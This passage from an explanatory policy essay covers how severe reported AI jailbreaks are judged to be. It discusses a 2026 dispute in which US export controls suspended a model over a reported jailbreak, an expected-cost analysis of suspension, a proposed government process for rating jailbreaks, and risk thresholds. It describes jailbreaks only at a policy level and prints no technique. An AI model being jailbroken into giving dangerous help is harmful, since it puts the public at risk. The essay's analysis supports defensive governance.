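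Whoever does the scoring may also have a stake in the result. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that measured the cost of getting past safeguards, and has tested models for many developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he and his co-authors complain that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. A shared scale gives both sides common terms for discussing severity, but someone still has to decide whether a capability gain scores 1 or 3.

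### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was about how severe a jailbreak was, and it took place before either scale existed. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that worked for only a few requests, for which it had seen only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". By CNAS's account, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. No government had restricted an AI model this way before.

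The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. A credible partner's word is good evidence that a jailbreak exists, but Anthropic mainly argued that this one added little. Resilient Cyber reports that the weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Both questions affect the expected costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending the model costs its users and Anthropic $10 million a day, and that there is a 10% chance the jailbreak is serious enough to cause $200 million of harm a day. Leaving the model available would cause an expected $20 million of harm a day, so the government would be right to suspend it. But if attackers could do more than half of that harm with other models, suspension would prevent less than $10 million of harm a day and would not be worth its cost. If Anthropic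 was right that weaker models could do the same things, the suspension prevented very little harm.

The government may not have known which was true, and a suspension can give it time to find out. The controls kept the model offline for 19 days, which would cost $190 million at $10 million a day. If three days of testing could have settled whether the jailbreak was serious, and there was a 10% chance that it was, then suspending the model for those three days, and for the other 16 only if it was serious, would have had an expected cost of $30 million + 0.1 × $160 million = $46 million. With these numbers, the ability to assess a jailbreak quickly is worth about $144 million, even if the government was right to act at once.

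CNAS proposes a standing process of this kind. Government specialists would reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, which would test Anthropic's claim directly. They would judge how many kinds of request it works for, whether it survives long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the abilities it unlocks are, and how many people could obtain it. The response could range from a fix, to identity checks, to withdrawing the model. CNAS doesn't set out how to combine the four judgements or what level of risk would justify each response, so officials would have to decide both.

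Governments may be too cautious when they make this choice. The public will blame officials for an attack they could have prevented, but probably not for work that customers couldn't do while a model was offline. Developers have the opposite incentive, which is a reason to have a third party rate jailbreaks.

A US government testing centre checked how well Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Lutnick also wanted to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, a broader aim than fixing one jailbreak. Anthropic pledged to develop its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and to give government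 partners earlier access to future models that are substantially more capable, according to Quartz (2026). Earlier access would let officials do some of the testing before a model has customers who would lose access to it.

### The case for simple thresholds

Researchers produce most of the explicit estimates of expected harm, as in the quantitative models by Clymer and colleagues and by Murray and colleagues. Companies use thresholds to decide which models need strict safeguards. They weigh the drawbacks of stricter measures against harm more informally when they decide how strict a classifier should be or how long to delay a launch.

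In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability, but they argue that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough. They recommend that companies set limits on risk, use them to work out where the capability thresholds should be, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

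This argument is strong when a model clearly passes or fails a test. Outsiders can repeat a test but not an expert's guess about the number of ransomware gangs, and an impatient executive can change the guess more easily than the test result. The argument is weaker for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, because their tests were inconclusive and the companies had to judge whether the remaining doubt justified the burden of the safeguards.

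The approach also depends on companies carrying out its middle step. In the stopping model, the right threshold fell when attackers' resources grew. A company that sets a threshold once and then tests only its models wouldn't notice this growth. It has to re-estimate attackers' resources periodically, even if it never uses those estimates to decide on a particular model.
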